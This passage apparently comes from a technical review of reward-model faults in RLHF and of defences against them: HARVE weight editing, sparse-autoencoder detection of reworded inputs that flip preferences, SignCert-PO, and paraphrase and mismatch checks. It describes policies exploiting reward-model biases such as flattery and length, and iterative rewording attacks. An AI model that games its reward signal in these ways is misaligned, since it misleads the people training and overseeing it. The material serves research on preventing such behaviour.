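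Eight public reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but results for some faults were much worse. When the faulty answer was missing its caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

HARVE edits the weights $w$ of the reward head, the last layer, whose output is the score $w^\top h$ for a response with features $h$. For each targeted fault, it takes the training pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty answer and averages the difference in features between the two answers. This gives one direction per fault. If $P$ is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

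$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4. A good answer has feature values 1 and 2 and scores 11, while a faulty one has 3 and 2 and scores 17. The fault changes only the first feature. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit sets the first weight to 0 and both answers score 8. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the weight becomes −0.75, so the good answer scores 7.25 and the faulty one 5.75.

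The tie at $\alpha = 1$ occurs because removing a direction completely makes the average score difference zero over the pairs used to find it. For the good answers to score higher, $\alpha$ has to exceed 1, so that the edited model penalizes the features it used to reward. Liu and colleagues chose a value above 1 for all eight models, and as high as 2.5 for one. An edit that strong could overcorrect, for instance by penalizing an answer whose confidence is justified.

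According to the paper's results table, the edit raised the average rate at which models chose the good answer on the targeted faults from 62% to 86%, though the paper's text gives a gain of 21 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with ordinary preferences, reached only 70%. On pairs where the faulty answer was sycophantic, every model improved, by 6 to 25 points. On the faults that the edit didn't target, five models improved and three got worse by up to 2 points.

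Seven of the eight models also improved on RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. This suggests that the directions aren't specific to legal questions, but the test isn't fully independent, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when they chose $\alpha$.

The edit needs no retraining and doesn't slow down scoring. It does need access to the model's weights and examples of each fault, though there were only about 20 training pairs per fault, and only the pairs that fooled the model were used. GPT-5-mini wrote the faulty versions of the legal answers, so the directions may partly capture GPT-5-mini's writing style.

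HARVE can reduce a learned bias that a whole ensemble shares, because the labeled pairs supply outside information about which answer is better. It would miss a fault that nobody has collected examples of. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the edited models, so we don't know how quickly a policy would find another fault to exploit.

### Detecting preferences that depend on wording

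Isolated errors close to ordinary text need a different approach because they don't involve an obvious feature such as length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for signs of these errors in the reward model's internal activity. It mainly uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a set of 16,384. These features are meant to separate patterns that are mixed together in the original activity.

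The first step was to find examples of unstable preferences. A search identified the words that most affected the scores, and GPT-4o reworded them without changing the meaning. These steps were repeated until the reward model's preference flipped, up to 15 times. On a set of questions about harmful behavior, the search flipped between 31% and 53% of the correct preferences, depending on the reward model. A simpler attack added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.

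A small classifier then learned to tell the altered pairs from the originals using the differences between the two answers' features. Another method learned a correction to add to each answer's score. The table gives results for a Skywork reward model based on Llama. The first two columns of percentages show how often the classifier was right, and the last shows how many flipped preferences the correction restored.

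| Alteration | Detection from original activity | Detection from sparse features | Preferences restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by GPT-4o | 51% | 95% | 21% |
| Rewording by Claude, not seen in training | 54% | 73% | 18% |
| Added phrases | 69% | 94% | 81% |
| New added phrases, not seen in training | 55% | 83% | 69% |

The correction preserved at least 94% of the preferences that were already correct, but restored only about a fifth of those that rewording had flipped. Detection is therefore more useful than correction here, since developers could have a person check suspicious pairs.

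The 95% probably overstates how well the classifier detects instability. The classifier learned to separate GPT-4o's rewordings from the original answers, so it could do well partly by recognizing GPT-4o's style. The drop to 73% on Claude's rewordings is consistent with this. A better test would include rewordings that left the preference unchanged.

The method requires access to the reward model's internal activity, a sparse autoencoder trained on it and a collection of successful attacks. It would miss most learned biases, because features that respond to length or flattery are also active in ordinary answers, which the classifier is trained to treat as normal. The classifier also needs two answers to compare, but a reward model scores one response at a time during policy training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves monitoring policy training to future work.

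### Giving less weight to fragile updates

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how the policy learns from the reward model without changing the reward model itself. Their method, SignCert-PO, applies to algorithms such as GRPO, in which a response's advantage is its score minus the average for its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a reward model error that changes the advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

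The method measures how much the reward head would have to change to reverse the sign. Let $h_j$ be the features of response $j$ and $\bar h$ the average features of its group. The advantage is $A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. If the weights change by a vector of length $\epsilon$, the advantage changes by at most $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that can bring it to zero therefore has length

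$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the advantage's absolute value divided by $\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, the distance between the response's features and the group's average. This moves the advantage toward zero by $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, and past zero if $\Delta_j$ is less than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response with an advantage of 2 and a distance of 4 keeps an advantage of 1.6. If its distance is 40, the advantage becomes −2, and training discourages the response. The method sets $\epsilon$ for each batch so that a chosen fraction of responses have a $\Delta_j$ below it.

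For responses that score above average, this works like an uncertainty penalty that grows with distance from the rest of the group instead of from the training data. For responses that score below average, it does the opposite, so an unusual response with a slightly negative advantage can be reinforced.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction following, with a gold model as the judge. The method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of AdvPO and an ensemble with a disagreement penalty. It also adds little overhead, because it needs neither additional reward models nor the original preference data.

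The method is efficient because it uses no outside information, but this also means it can't detect a bias that the reward model has learned strongly. Suppose a padded answer wrongly has an advantage of 2 but a distance of only 1 from the group's average. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the penalty lowers its advantage only to 1.9. If every response in the group becomes more flattering, the average moves with them and the distances may not change. The method is better suited to catching a single response whose features are far from those of the others, as some gibberish might be. The experiments also couldn't reveal biases that the reward model shared with the judge, because the judge was a gold model.

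### Can a score be checked for consistency?

Tian and colleagues' round-trip check works because a predicted trajectory has to fit the actions that are supposed to cause it. Reward scores alone can't contradict one another, even when they are wrong. If one response scores 2 points more than a second, and the second scores 3 more than a third, the first scores 5 more than the third. A consistency check on reward scores therefore needs outside knowledge of how the scores of different inputs should be related.

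A paraphrase test checks whether rewording an answer changes its score much, which it shouldn't. The flipped preferences described above show that reward models can fail this test. A developer could score several rewordings of each response and use the average or the lowest score. Suppose an isolated error adds 5 points to one wording and nothing to four others. If the wordings are otherwise equally good, averaging reduces the error to 1 point, and taking the lowest score removes it. This should work especially well against adversarial examples, because the reward model scores most inputs similar to them correctly.

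*Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't test this use. It searched for rewordings that flipped the reward model's preference, so a few random rewordings would probably reveal fewer errors. A second model would also have to reword each response, and the reward model would have to score every version. The test would miss length bias and flattery, because a faithful rewording of a long, flattering answer is still long and flattering.

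A mismatch test pairs an answer with an unrelated question and checks whether its score drops. The score should drop because a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. One of Tiwari and colleagues' two process reward models failed this test. The test requires only one extra score per response, and it can expose a reward model whose scores don't depend on the question. It would miss a flattering answer that is specific to the question, because that answer's score should also drop when the question changes.

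An independent verifier, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer, is the closest equivalent to executing a robot's plan. Its result doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the response, so it can catch all three kinds of reward-model error when they lead to a wrong answer. But someone has to write the program and supply the correct answers, and it would still miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Most open-ended tasks have no such program, and Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that another reward model is a poor substitute.

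Written rubrics extend checking to open-ended tasks by replacing one overall judgment with several specific ones. A criterion such as "mentions the main side effects" is harder to satisfy with flattery than a question about which answer is better. But a language model usually applies the criteria, and policies can learn to exploit its biases, as the experiments with planted biases showed. A rubric also can't penalize a fault that none of its criteria mention, and each criterion adds to the work of writing and judging.
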